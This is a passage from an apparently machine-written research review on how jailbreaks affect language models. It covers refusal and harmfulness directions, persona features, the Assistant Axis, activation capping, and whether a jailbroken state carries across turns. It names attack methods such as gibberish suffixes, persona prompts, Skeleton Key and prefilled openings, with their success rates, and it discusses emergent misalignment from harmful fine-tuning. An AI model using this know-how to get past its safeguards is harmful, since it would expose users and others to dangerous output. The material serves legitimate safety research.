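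*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that harmfulness and refusal can be distinguished by token position. Activations cluster by whether the instruction is harmful at its last token, and by whether the model will refuse at the formatting tokens that follow. Deleting those formatting tokens lowered the refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B, and by about 15 percentage points for the two other models tested. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction and along the refusal direction had opposite effects in a task designed to separate them, which is stronger evidence than the clustering that the two are distinct.

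If noticing harm and refusing are separate inside the model, a jailbreak could succeed either by hiding the harm or by breaking the link between the two. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, summarizes the research as showing that a model may still represent a request as harmful under a jailbreak that suppresses its refusal. Skeleton Key looks like an example, because the model adds warnings to its harmful answers. Only a broken link would be expected to affect later requests, and even that would not change the model's tone or opinions.

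### What different jailbreaks have in common

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared jailbreaks using 25 types, mostly taken from Wei and colleagues, and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they calculated a "jailbreak vector", the average difference between a model's activations on requests with and without the jailbreak. They compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most pairs had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0.

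They then took successful jailbreaks and subtracted a vector from the model's activations as it replied. The vector usually came from a different type of jailbreak. They also added the vectors to the model's activations when it was given plain harmful requests.

| Model | Success after subtracting a jailbreak vector | Success after subtracting a random vector | Success after adding a jailbreak vector | Success after adding a random vector |
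|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13% | 66% | 34–83% | 3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–14% | 57% | 43–89% | 19% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–0.4% | 61% | 27–93% | 0% |
| MPT 7B | 0–11% | 71% | 41–69% | 19% |

The ranges cover the different types of jailbreak, and success before subtraction was 100% by design. The vector from gibberish strings stopped role-play jailbreaks as well as other gibberish, and vectors also transferred between Wei and colleagues' two categories, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. The random vectors serve as a control, because any disturbance can spoil an answer. On Qwen, some of the apparent protection from the random vector came from replies that had broken down into fragments.

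Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share a component. That seems right, but the component may only be the reduced tendency to refuse. Every successful jailbreak must reduce refusal somehow, so every jailbreak vector is likely to point partly away from the refusal direction. Subtracting one would then push the model back towards refusing, and Arditi and colleagues had shown that such a push is enough to make a model refuse harmless questions about yoga. The subtraction test used only harmful requests, so a vector that made the model refuse everything would have scored just as well.

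The researchers also tested a more specific explanation, that jailbreaks work by making requests seem less harmful to the model. Most of the effective jailbreaks lowered the strength of a harmfulness direction by the end of the prompt, but larger drops didn't reliably go with higher success rates. Hiding the request among innocent writing tasks lowered it most but wasn't the most effective approach. On Qwen, a prompt that asked the model to play an evil confidant succeeded 97% of the time with a fairly small drop. This is consistent with the model recognizing the harm and answering anyway, but a persona could produce this pattern as easily as an instruction that outweighs safety training.

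### Shared representations and transfer

Some jailbreaks work on more than one model, which suggests that those models share a weakness. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this with 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten replies to each of the 10,329 prompts. They measured a prompt's strength on a model as the average score a judge gave the ten replies.

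They measured how similarly two models represent text by using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two models' complete sets of neighbouring pairs, the similarity is

$$\frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

The measure is 1 if the models share every neighbour and 0 if they share none. Because the prompts were harmless, it should reflect how the models represent ordinary text rather than how they refuse.

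The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Every highly similar pair shared jailbreaks, as did some dissimilar pairs. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues then made models more alike by training one on another's answers to harmless instructions only, and jailbreaks transferred better afterwards. This result suggests that similarity causes transfer, and it led them to argue that jailbreaks exploit how models represent text in context, as well as gaps in safety training.

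These results concern what models have in common, not what jailbreaks have in common. They would look the same if two similar models had the same 33 separate weaknesses, one for each strategy, or if both had learned similar sets of characters. The evidence therefore helps explain why jailbreaks transfer between models, but it doesn't favour the mode claim over the alternatives.

### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

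The strongest evidence against a single mechanism comes from Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They combined 35 attack methods with 300 harmful requests and reported a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts, although those figures multiply to 10,500. They ran the attempts on five open models with three to eight billion parameters, then trained probes (small classifiers) to predict from a model's activations at the last token of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed.

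The probes were right over 80% of the time for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two on attack methods seen in training, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then left out each of the ten most successful methods in turn, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing one. Accuracy often dropped below chance, and averages were typically under 70%. The exception was a Mistral model, which they say had no safety fine-tuning. They concluded that different attacks rely on distinct features of the prompt.

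This conflicts with Ball and colleagues' finding less than it seems to, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared prompts with and without a jailbreak, whereas Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. If every attack pushes the activations away from refusal, the push is present in the failures too, so detecting it does little to help a probe tell them from the successes. A probe can also score well by recognizing the attack method. On Llama 3.1 8B, the typical method succeeded about 4% of the time and the best one 40%, so identifying the method helps predict whether a prompt will succeed. This doesn't help with a method the probe has never seen, whether or not the underlying mechanism is the same.

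The features that the probes found do affect behaviour, however, even if they aren't common to all attacks. When the researchers used non-linear probes to decide how to alter a model's activations, they could nearly double the rate of harmful compliance or reduce it about as well as extra safety training did. Together, the two studies are consistent with jailbreaks that begin differently but all end up reducing refusal. That counts against a universal "jailbreak mode" that every successful attack triggers, but it leaves open whether particular attacks, such as those using personas, put the model into a mode of their own.

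The result also matters for defence, because an activation monitor trained only on known attacks may miss a new kind entirely.

### The first words of a reply

These studies all focus mainly on the prompt. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) looked at the reply instead, and argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how the reply begins.

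Qi and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when they started each reply with a short apology and the beginning of a refusal. For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model already predicts that a refusal will follow such an opening, so safety training can make a model look safe just by making the opening likely. They call this a shortcut to a "safety mode".

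To see whether real chat models had taken the shortcut, they compared each chat model with its base model on the text of harmful answers. At each token $k$ they calculated

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities for the next token and grows as they differ. It was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as its base model would.

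A hypothetical example shows why this is fragile. Suppose training cuts the probability that a reply opens agreeably from 50% to 0.1%, but the model still completes the harmful answer 90% of the time after such an opening. A harmful answer then appears in 0.09% of replies, but if an attacker forces the opening, the rate is 90%. In the researchers' experiment, the chat version of Llama 2 7B continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

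This account is consistent with the work on directions. The refusal direction may largely determine whether a reply opens with a refusal, and the opening may determine most of what follows. Jailbreaks that reduce activation along that direction and jailbreaks that dictate the opening would then act at different points in the same sequence. Within one reply, this resembles a switch, because a few tokens determine which of two very different continuations follows. But Qi and colleagues judged single replies, and the opening of one reply need not affect the next.

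### Training a model to recover

If the weakness lies in the opening, a model trained to turn back after a bad start should resist jailbreaks better. Qi and colleagues made 256 training examples, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Ordinary safety training raises the probability of $r$ given $x$ alone. They also raised

$$\pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

the probability of a refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. They set $k$ to zero half the time and otherwise drew it at random from 1 to 100. Harmless requests in the mix helped to preserve the model's usefulness, and its win rate against an older OpenAI model slipped only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

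| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Gibberish string, main test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Gibberish string, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, main test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, another test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

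The improvement against supplied openings is the least surprising, since the training examples had the same form. The gibberish strings are a better test of the theory. They became much less effective, which supports the idea that they work largely by producing an agreeable opening. But they kept a good part of their effect on a model that nearly always recovered from such openings, so they probably also work in another way. They may draw attention away from the harmful request, as Arditi and colleagues found, and this could continue throughout the reply because the string stays in the context.

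The training is also relevant to Nardo's claim that a model that has turned bad doesn't turn back. As one of his critics had predicted, models usually recovered after training on examples of an assistant correcting itself. A few hundred artificial examples were enough. At least within a reply, whether a model returns to refusing depends heavily on how its developers trained it.

Later research has extended safety training deeper into the reply in other ways. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of ordinary training has usually faded, average suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with a standard method. The models were also more resistant to attacks that supply the opening of the reply.

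*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that an ordinary model can still carry a strong internal signal that an answer is harmful while it is giving that answer. The method inserts the formatting tokens that normally open the assistant's turn partway through a harmful reply, then reads the activations at those tokens. These activations mark the reply as harmful more clearly the further it has gone, and much more clearly than activations at the reply's own tokens do. This weakens any version of the mode claim in which a jailbroken model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the same signal would appear if the model were playing a character who knows the answer is harmful and gives it anyway.

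## Whether a jailbroken model has taken on another character

If a jailbreak gives a model another character, more should change than how often the model refuses. But the new character need not be malicious. An obedient character would write a scam email on request, yet if asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it would give much the same bland answer as the assistant. A malicious character would bring up conquest and punishment without encouragement. Most jailbreak experiments use only harmful requests, which both characters would comply with, so the results can't show which character the model has taken on.

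### Obedience without malice

The clearest examples of malicious models come from fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o expressed a wish to harm people after they trained it on insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training on wrong advice about eight subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

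Wang and colleagues asked each model 44 questions of this sort and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They also tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed refusals from this model's training examples and then rewarded it for answering every request, so it is a fair stand-in for a character that obeys everyone. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, and these fell in a few narrow areas, such as recommending suicide to a vulnerable user. When the researchers trained it on wrong advice, it became about as misaligned as ordinary GPT-4o did after the same training.

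A model can therefore stop refusing requests and still keep most of the assistant's character. The separation isn't perfect, because the model recommended suicide without prompting, which Wang and colleagues suspect came from training it to answer everything. Both kinds of training changed the weights, so these experiments show that obedience and malice can be separated, but not which of them a jailbreak produces.

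### A feature for toxic characters

To find out what had changed inside the malicious models, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at any one token. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. Their autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from the base version of GPT-4o.

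The researchers measured how active each feature was on the 44 questions before and after the harmful training, and picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen. They then added each of these features to the original model's activations to see which ones made it misaligned. Ten features caused misalignment when added to the original model and reduced it when subtracted from the malicious ones. The strongest of the ten activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations produces answers in the style of a comically evil villain, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

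The toxic persona feature also responds to jailbreaks, especially those that assign a character. Wang and colleagues took 15,000 prompts from a collection Shen and colleagues had gathered online, and used another model to mark the ones that described a transgressive character in detail. The feature is more active on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than on a randomly chosen prompt from the rest 93% of the time, and more active than on an ordinary harmless instruction 96% of the time. Wang and colleagues call all 15,000 prompts jailbreaks, but Shen and colleagues had classed less than a tenth of their original collection as jailbreaks. The rest may therefore include many ordinary prompts, which would make the 93% easier to reach.

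This links jailbreaks directly to an internal representation of character, but it doesn't show that the model adopts the character. A feature that responds to villains' speech will probably respond to any prompt that describes a villain, whether or not the model goes on to act like one. The researchers sorted the prompts by wording and did not compare the jailbreaks that worked with those that failed.

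Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, provide better evidence of a model adopting another character. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for giving wrong advice, its reasoning referred to personas other than ChatGPT on many more questions than when they rewarded it for good advice. Some of these personas, including DAN, came from old jailbreaks. Presumably the model learned them in pretraining, as Marks and colleagues' theory would predict. But here too, the change was caused by training rather than by a user's jailbreak.

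Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found much the same pattern in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers traced these features across a million web documents, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

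But the malicious models don't all share one personality. Strengthening the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o makes it recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate about facts, while strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire does cause factual errors. Traits do change together in these models, but in smaller groups than they would if the models had taken on a single evil character.

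### How researchers found the Assistant Axis

Testing whether a jailbroken model has left its usual character also requires a measure of that character. *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, provides a method for building one. The method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. From this it automatically produces two contrasting groups of activations, and the difference between their averages gives a vector for the trait, as it does for refusal. Developers can use the vector to strengthen or suppress the trait, or to monitor it for unwanted changes. Chen and colleagues found vectors for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Their work suggests that activations contain measurable signs of character, though a vector for one trait can't show whether a whole set of traits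 has changed.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the method from single traits to whole characters. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan. Three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same 240 questions under every prompt. The researchers discarded the answers in which a model had not played the role, and averaged the activations from the rest to get a vector for each role.

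They then looked for the line along which these role vectors differed most. It ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. Any two of the three models placed the roles along it in very similar ways, with a correlation above 0.92. When the models answered without a role, their activations lay almost at the consultants' end, about 3% of the way along the range. On the other main lines of variation, they lay much nearer the middle. This suggested a simpler definition. If $\bar h_0$ is the average activation for the default assistant, and $\bar h_r$ the average for role $r$ in a set $R$ of fully played roles, the Assistant Axis is

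$$v = \bar h_0 - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \bar h_r$$

Pushing a model along this axis changes several things at once, as we would expect if it were taking on another character. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. When Lu and colleagues pushed it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often made the models write in a mystical, theatrical style.

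Lu and colleagues also tested the axis against jailbreaks, using 1,100 combinations of a persona and a question from jailbreaks that Shah and colleagues had generated. These got harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Pushing the models along the axis towards the Assistant sharply reduced harmful answers but made refusals only slightly more common, and only in some models. The models usually still engaged with the question but steered it towards something harmless. If the axis were just the refusal direction, refusals should have risen much more.

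### Which conversations move a model along the axis

A model can drift away from the Assistant without any jailbreak. Lu and colleagues tested three models by having other AI systems play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted well away when the user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss whether the AI was conscious. This happened whichever AI system played the user.

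The content of a user's message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message. That fits a character that keeps adjusting to the conversation better than one that takes over and stays.

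Leaving the Assistant character makes harmful answers more likely. In another test, the researchers gave a model one of the 275 roles and a harmless question, then asked a harmful question without further disguise. The test covered 2,750 opening exchanges and 440 harmful questions. The model's position on the axis during the harmless answer correlated with its later rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. This is close to the test of generality that the mode claim needs, because the opening exchange did not mention the later request, although the instruction to play the role remained in the context.

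With a correlation of that size, position on the axis explains only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Much of the rest depends on which character the model is playing. Angels and demons lie about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers. Models near the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers. The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, but gives little indication of whether the new one is obedient, malicious or simply odd.

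In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, a persona jailbreak weakened during the conversation. A prompt cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, and the model's position on the axis fell as it began to comply. It fell further when the user asked about the broker's background, but rose again when the user asked for ordinary explanations of how to do things. After enough of these requests, Qwen was back in the Assistant's usual range and refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns. This was a single conversation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model cannot leave the character.

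### Holding a model near the Assistant

If leaving the Assistant causes harmful answers, preventing the move should reduce them. Lu and colleagues tested this with a method they call activation capping, which changes an activation $h$ only when its strength along the axis falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Suppose $v$ has length one and $\tau$ is 5. An activation of strength 7 doesn't change, because the minimum is zero. An activation of strength 2 gives $2 - 5 = -3$, so the formula adds $3v$, raising the strength to 5. The researchers set the threshold near the Assistant's typical value and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

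Capping reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. The models' scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed, and some rose slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the capping settings after comparing many on the same tests, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new tests.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the activations and the behaviour changed as a result. It makes a good case that moving away from the Assistant is part of how persona jailbreaks work, but it is incomplete. A 60% reduction from success rates of between 65% and 88% still leaves at least a quarter of the attempts successful. And when the researchers replayed the insider-trading conversation with capping, Qwen still accepted the role of broker but refused the harmful requests or suggested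 ethical alternatives. A model can evidently play a dishonest character while keeping the Assistant's judgment about what to reveal.

All the jailbreaks in these tests assigned a persona, so the results don't show whether encoded requests or gibberish strings move a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues also note that none of the three models they tested was a frontier model or was trained to reason, and that one straight line probably misses much of what makes up the Assistant.

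### The same attack under different personalities

If a new character were enough to weaken refusals, giving a model an ordinary personality might weaken them too. Park, Kim and colleagues tested something close to this in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (August 2026). They wrote each attack against a model in its default condition, then reused the same text and changed only the system prompt. Five system prompts each gave the model a high level of one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). None of them mentioned safety.

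The team tested seven open models, mostly with seven or eight billion parameters, against three automated attacks. One used a second model to keep rewriting the request, one used the target's token probabilities to guide the search, and one evolved new prompts from human-written jailbreaks. The table gives the results for the attack that used token probabilities.

| Model | Success with no personality prompt | Range across the five personalities |
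|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 10–58% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 6–38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88% | 72–84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 38–86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 90–96% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 92–100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 94–98% |

In 18 of the 21 model-attack pairings, at least one personality made the attack more successful. Some personalities made attacks much less successful. The attack that evolved prompts worked on Llama 3.1 8B 54% of the time by default, but only 2% under one of the personalities.

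Without an attack, every model refused every harmful request under every personality. An ordinary change of character, which should alter a model's tone and professed traits across many subjects, was therefore not enough to make any model comply. The conscientious personality, which is not a villainous one, raised Llama 2 7B's rate from 2% to 58% under one attack, raised it by four points under a second, and left it unchanged under the third.

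Park and colleagues reworded each personality prompt ten times for Llama 2 13B. The five traits kept the same order, with the highest success rate for openness and the lowest for agreeableness, so the meaning of the prompt evidently matters, but so does the wording. The original agreeable prompt lowered the success rate from the default of 14% to 6%, while its ten rewordings averaged 18.4%. Everyday roles from a public list of prompts had effects at least as large. A philosophy tutor raised the rate by 50 points, and an engineer who optimizes code lowered it by 10.

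The researchers also trained a classifier to predict from Llama 2 13B's activations whether an attack would succeed. Each personality's average position along the classifier's direction had a correlation of 0.94 with its success rate, but the classifier had learned from successes and failures under those same personalities. The correlation fell to 0.61 when the researchers tested the classifier on the everyday roles instead. They did not alter the activations, so they do not claim that the direction causes the successes.

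These results fit a weakened tendency to refuse better than a switch of mode. On this view, an attack brings a model close to the point where it stops refusing, and a personality prompt moves it slightly one way or the other. The prompt would then noticeably affect models that the attack breaks about half the time, but have little effect on models that it already breaks nearly every time. This is roughly the pattern in the table.

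### When jailbroken models make more mistakes

A change of character could also affect how well a model does ordinary tasks, since a model playing a reckless schemer may be careless with arithmetic. Some jailbreaks make models less accurate, but a change of character isn't the only possible reason.

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) tested ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models on 11,000 harmless questions on subjects such as grammar, humour and mathematics. Adding a space, a greeting or a thank-you to the prompt changed ChatGPT's overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Adding one of four popular jailbreaks lowered it from 78.6% to between 4.1% and 67.1%.

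The two largest drops are weak evidence of reduced ability, because about 90% of ChatGPT's replies under those jailbreaks were invalid, and most of those were refusals. The study used the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which Shen and colleagues had found refusing simple arithmetic when the prompt included a known jailbreak. The other two jailbreaks produced few invalid replies. Accuracy fell to 60.4% under a prompt that told the model to play an evil confidant, and to 67.1% under one that restricted the model's wording to prevent refusals and assigned no character. The character may explain some of the difference between these two results, but the drop to 67.1% needs another explanation.

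Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a cleaner way to measure lost ability. A judge can't easily tell whether a bomb design would work, so they made models refuse questions with known answers, for example by training them to decline mathematics. They then used jailbreaks to get past these artificial refusals and checked whether the answers were right. They define the tax as

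$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

and leave out the questions that the model still refuses, so that failed jailbreaks don't count as mistakes.

Of eight jailbreak methods, having a second model repeatedly rewrite the request reduced accuracy the most. On school mathematics, it removed 91% of Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy, which implies a fall from about 94% to about 8%. Filling the context with examples of forbidden questions and answers barely reduced accuracy. How often a method succeeded was not clearly related to how much it reduced accuracy. If successful jailbreaks all moved the model into the same mode, one would expect them to affect its arithmetic more similarly.

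The pattern makes more sense if long, odd or heavily altered prompts distract the model. A model that has to follow elaborate instructions, decode a cipher or pick a question out of a story may make mistakes for that reason alone. Rewriting a prompt can also remove information needed to answer the question. Nikolić and colleagues tried to limit this risk in some versions by forbidding changes to the question itself.

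In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for distraction. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of science questions, mostly in biology, and tried ten ways of asking each question to get the best performance from the jailbroken model. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model they tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. This conflicts with Nikolić and colleagues' finding that larger models lost just as much accuracy, though the two teams used different attacks and model families.

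Accuracy fell further the more text a jailbreak added, with a rank correlation of 0.69. This held both among jailbreaks that used ciphers and among those that didn't. With ciphers, accuracy depended heavily on whether the model could decode the text, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Accuracy also tended to fall more on questions that required more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complicated jailbreak takes up reasoning capacity the model would otherwise use on the question, but they did not test this directly.

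Claude models more capable than Haiku 4.5 lose less than 10% of their accuracy under jailbreaks based on role play or injected instructions. A drop in accuracy is therefore a poor sign that a model has taken on another character. Models can lose accuracy without taking one on, and can apparently play one without losing much. A better test would look at the kind of mistakes a model makes. On yes-or-no questions, a distracted model should score at least about 50%, as it would by guessing, while a model that lies in character could score well below that.

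### Which jailbreaks fit a change of character

The idea that a jailbroken model has taken on another character fits persona jailbreaks best. These prompts change what a model writes even when it would have answered anyway, they work less well when researchers keep its activations close to the Assistant's, and they activate a feature that can make GPT-4o behave like a villain. But the prompt describes the character explicitly, so the model may only be following an instruction to play a part, as it would with a harmless role. The character also doesn't have to be malicious, and the model may adopt only part of it, as Qwen's scrupulous insider trader shows.

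Long runs of harmful examples are a second plausible way to make a model take on another character. Anil and colleagues found that examples on varied subjects also led the model to answer harmful questions on a subject the examples left out, which suggests that it inferred a general willingness to answer. The small loss in accuracy is consistent with an obedient character, but also with a model that had only learned to answer the forbidden questions.

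The evidence for a new character is much weaker for encoded requests and gibberish strings. How much a cipher lowers accuracy depends on whether the model can read it, and there is no obvious reason why decoding a question would change the model's personality. Gibberish strings barely lowered accuracy in any of the Claude models that Zhu and colleagues tested. That result alone doesn't rule out a new character, but Arditi and colleagues found that such a string weakens the refusal direction, which explains why the model complies without assuming a new character.

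A jailbreak can be universal while barely affecting the chat model. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated technique, searches for text that gets past the classifiers around a model. In tests on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology requests, the classifier let through 92% to 100% of the exchanges. These figures don't show how often the model complied, because the classifier would also have let through an exchange in which the model refused. The technique reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues hypothesize that the added text influences the classifier while the chat model ignores it and answers the question.

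It is harder to tell whether Skeleton Key changes a model's character. A model that accepts the new rule and attaches warnings to its answers sounds more like the obedient GPT-4o than the malicious one, but Microsoft did not report how models answered harmless questions after the attack. A simple test would be to ask a model Wang and colleagues' 44 questions after a successful Skeleton Key attack. If the model still gave the Assistant's usual answers about ruling the world, the attack would have removed its refusals but left its character much the same.

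## Whether a jailbroken state lasts through a conversation

Persona modulation and Skeleton Key were claimed to keep a model complying after its first harmful answer, without a new attack for each request. This is hard to show because the attack text stays in the context. If the model complies again at the next turn, the jailbreak may have changed how it treats the whole conversation, or the same text may just have worked a second time.

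### Separating the attack from the reply

Carry-over occurs when a successful jailbreak makes a model more likely to comply with a later request in the same conversation. The attack, the model's own compliant reply, or both could cause it. A proper test keeps or removes each of these texts independently, then measures the probability that the model complies with a plain harmful request on another subject in each of the four resulting conditions.

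| | Compliant reply kept | Compliant reply replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Attack text kept | $P_{11}$ | $P_{10}$ |
| Attack text removed | $P_{01}$ | $P_{00}$ |

The attack text alone adds $P_{10} - P_{00}$, and the reply alone adds $P_{01} - P_{00}$. If the attack text and the reply together add more than the sum of these two amounts, they reinforce each other.

Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests in an ordinary conversation and 30% after a successful jailbreak. If the rate stays at 30% when researchers replace the model's harmful reply but falls to 2% when they delete the attack, the attack text alone causes the increase. If the rate instead stays at 30% without the attack but falls to 2% without the reply, the model's own harmful reply is enough to keep it complying, which is much closer to what people mean by a mode. Removing both must end the effect, because the jailbreak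 never changed the model's weights.

A harmless answer of the same length is a better replacement for the compliant reply than a refusal, because a refusal may itself make the model more cautious. The model's later behavior may also depend on whether it treats the harmful answer as its own or as text the user quoted.

Researchers have built parts of this design for other purposes. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tests whether bad advice can make a model abandon a correct factual answer. The model answers a question, and the researchers record its reasoning and its choice. They then replay the question with different text before the advice: the model's full answer as its own previous turn, only its conclusion, the same text presented as another participant's work, or filler of the same length that contains no answer. The same substitutions would also work for a harmful answer.

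*Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The user applies increasing pressure for three turns. In some conditions, the pressure then stays in the context while the user retracts the claim or a system message announces a reset. In others, the pressure is deleted from the context. The same comparison for a jailbreak would distinguish a model that recovers when told to disregard the attack from one that recovers only when the attack is deleted.

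No published study appears to have run all four conditions on a successful jailbreak, and the largest experiment on later turns included only one of them.

### What happened at the second turn

In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that has answered one harmful question will answer others. They used 320 harmful questions from HarmBench, a standard test set, on 14 open models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, all from 2023 or early 2024. Four automated attacks supplied the first message. One added a gibberish string to the request, two used a second model to rewrite the request, and one evolved new prompts from hand-written jailbreaks.

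After each first question, whether or not the attack had worked, the researchers asked ten unrelated harmful questions, each as the second turn of its own conversation. That made 3,200 follow-ups for each model and attack. In a separate test, they asked eleven related follow-ups, such as requests for more detail, but only where the first attack had succeeded. These are the averages over the 15 models:

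| Attack | First question, with the attack | Unrelated second question | Related second question, after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish string | 46.1% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| Repeated rewriting | 37.7% | 20.4% | 56.1% |
| Branching rewriting | 43.4% | 21.2% | 52.9% |
| Evolved prompts | 43.9% | 28.7% | 64.7% |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. On unrelated questions, success ranged from 1.3% for Llama 2 13B to 71.9% for Zephyr, both with evolved prompts. The paper's text gives a success rate of around 30% to 40% on related questions for all models and attacks, but the rates in its table range from 10% to 93%.

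Yang and colleagues found that jailbreaking a model once had a limited effect on its answers to later, unrelated questions. On average, the models gave no harmful answer to at least seven in ten of these questions. Every attack did better on the question it was written for than on the one that followed, so attacking again worked better than relying on the earlier jailbreak. These results are much weaker than the paper's suggestion that a model jailbroken once might become a "universally 'harmful' model".

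The researchers never asked the same questions plainly in a fresh conversation, so it is also unclear how much of the jailbreak's effect carried over. Mistral 7B, which they describe as lacking reinforcement learning from human feedback, answered between 38% and 62% of the unrelated questions, but it might have answered many of them without any attack. Llama 2 7B answered 2% to 4%, and even a low rate of answering without an attack could account for most of those successes.

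The higher rate for related questions is poor evidence of a general change in the model. These questions have no obvious baseline, since a request to expand on the second step makes no sense without the first answer. Answering them is also easier, because a model that has just written a harmful answer can often add to it by continuing the same text. In addition, the judge counted any reply to a copyright question as a violation, and 80 of the 320 original questions concerned copyright.

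### Second turns that succeeded after a failure

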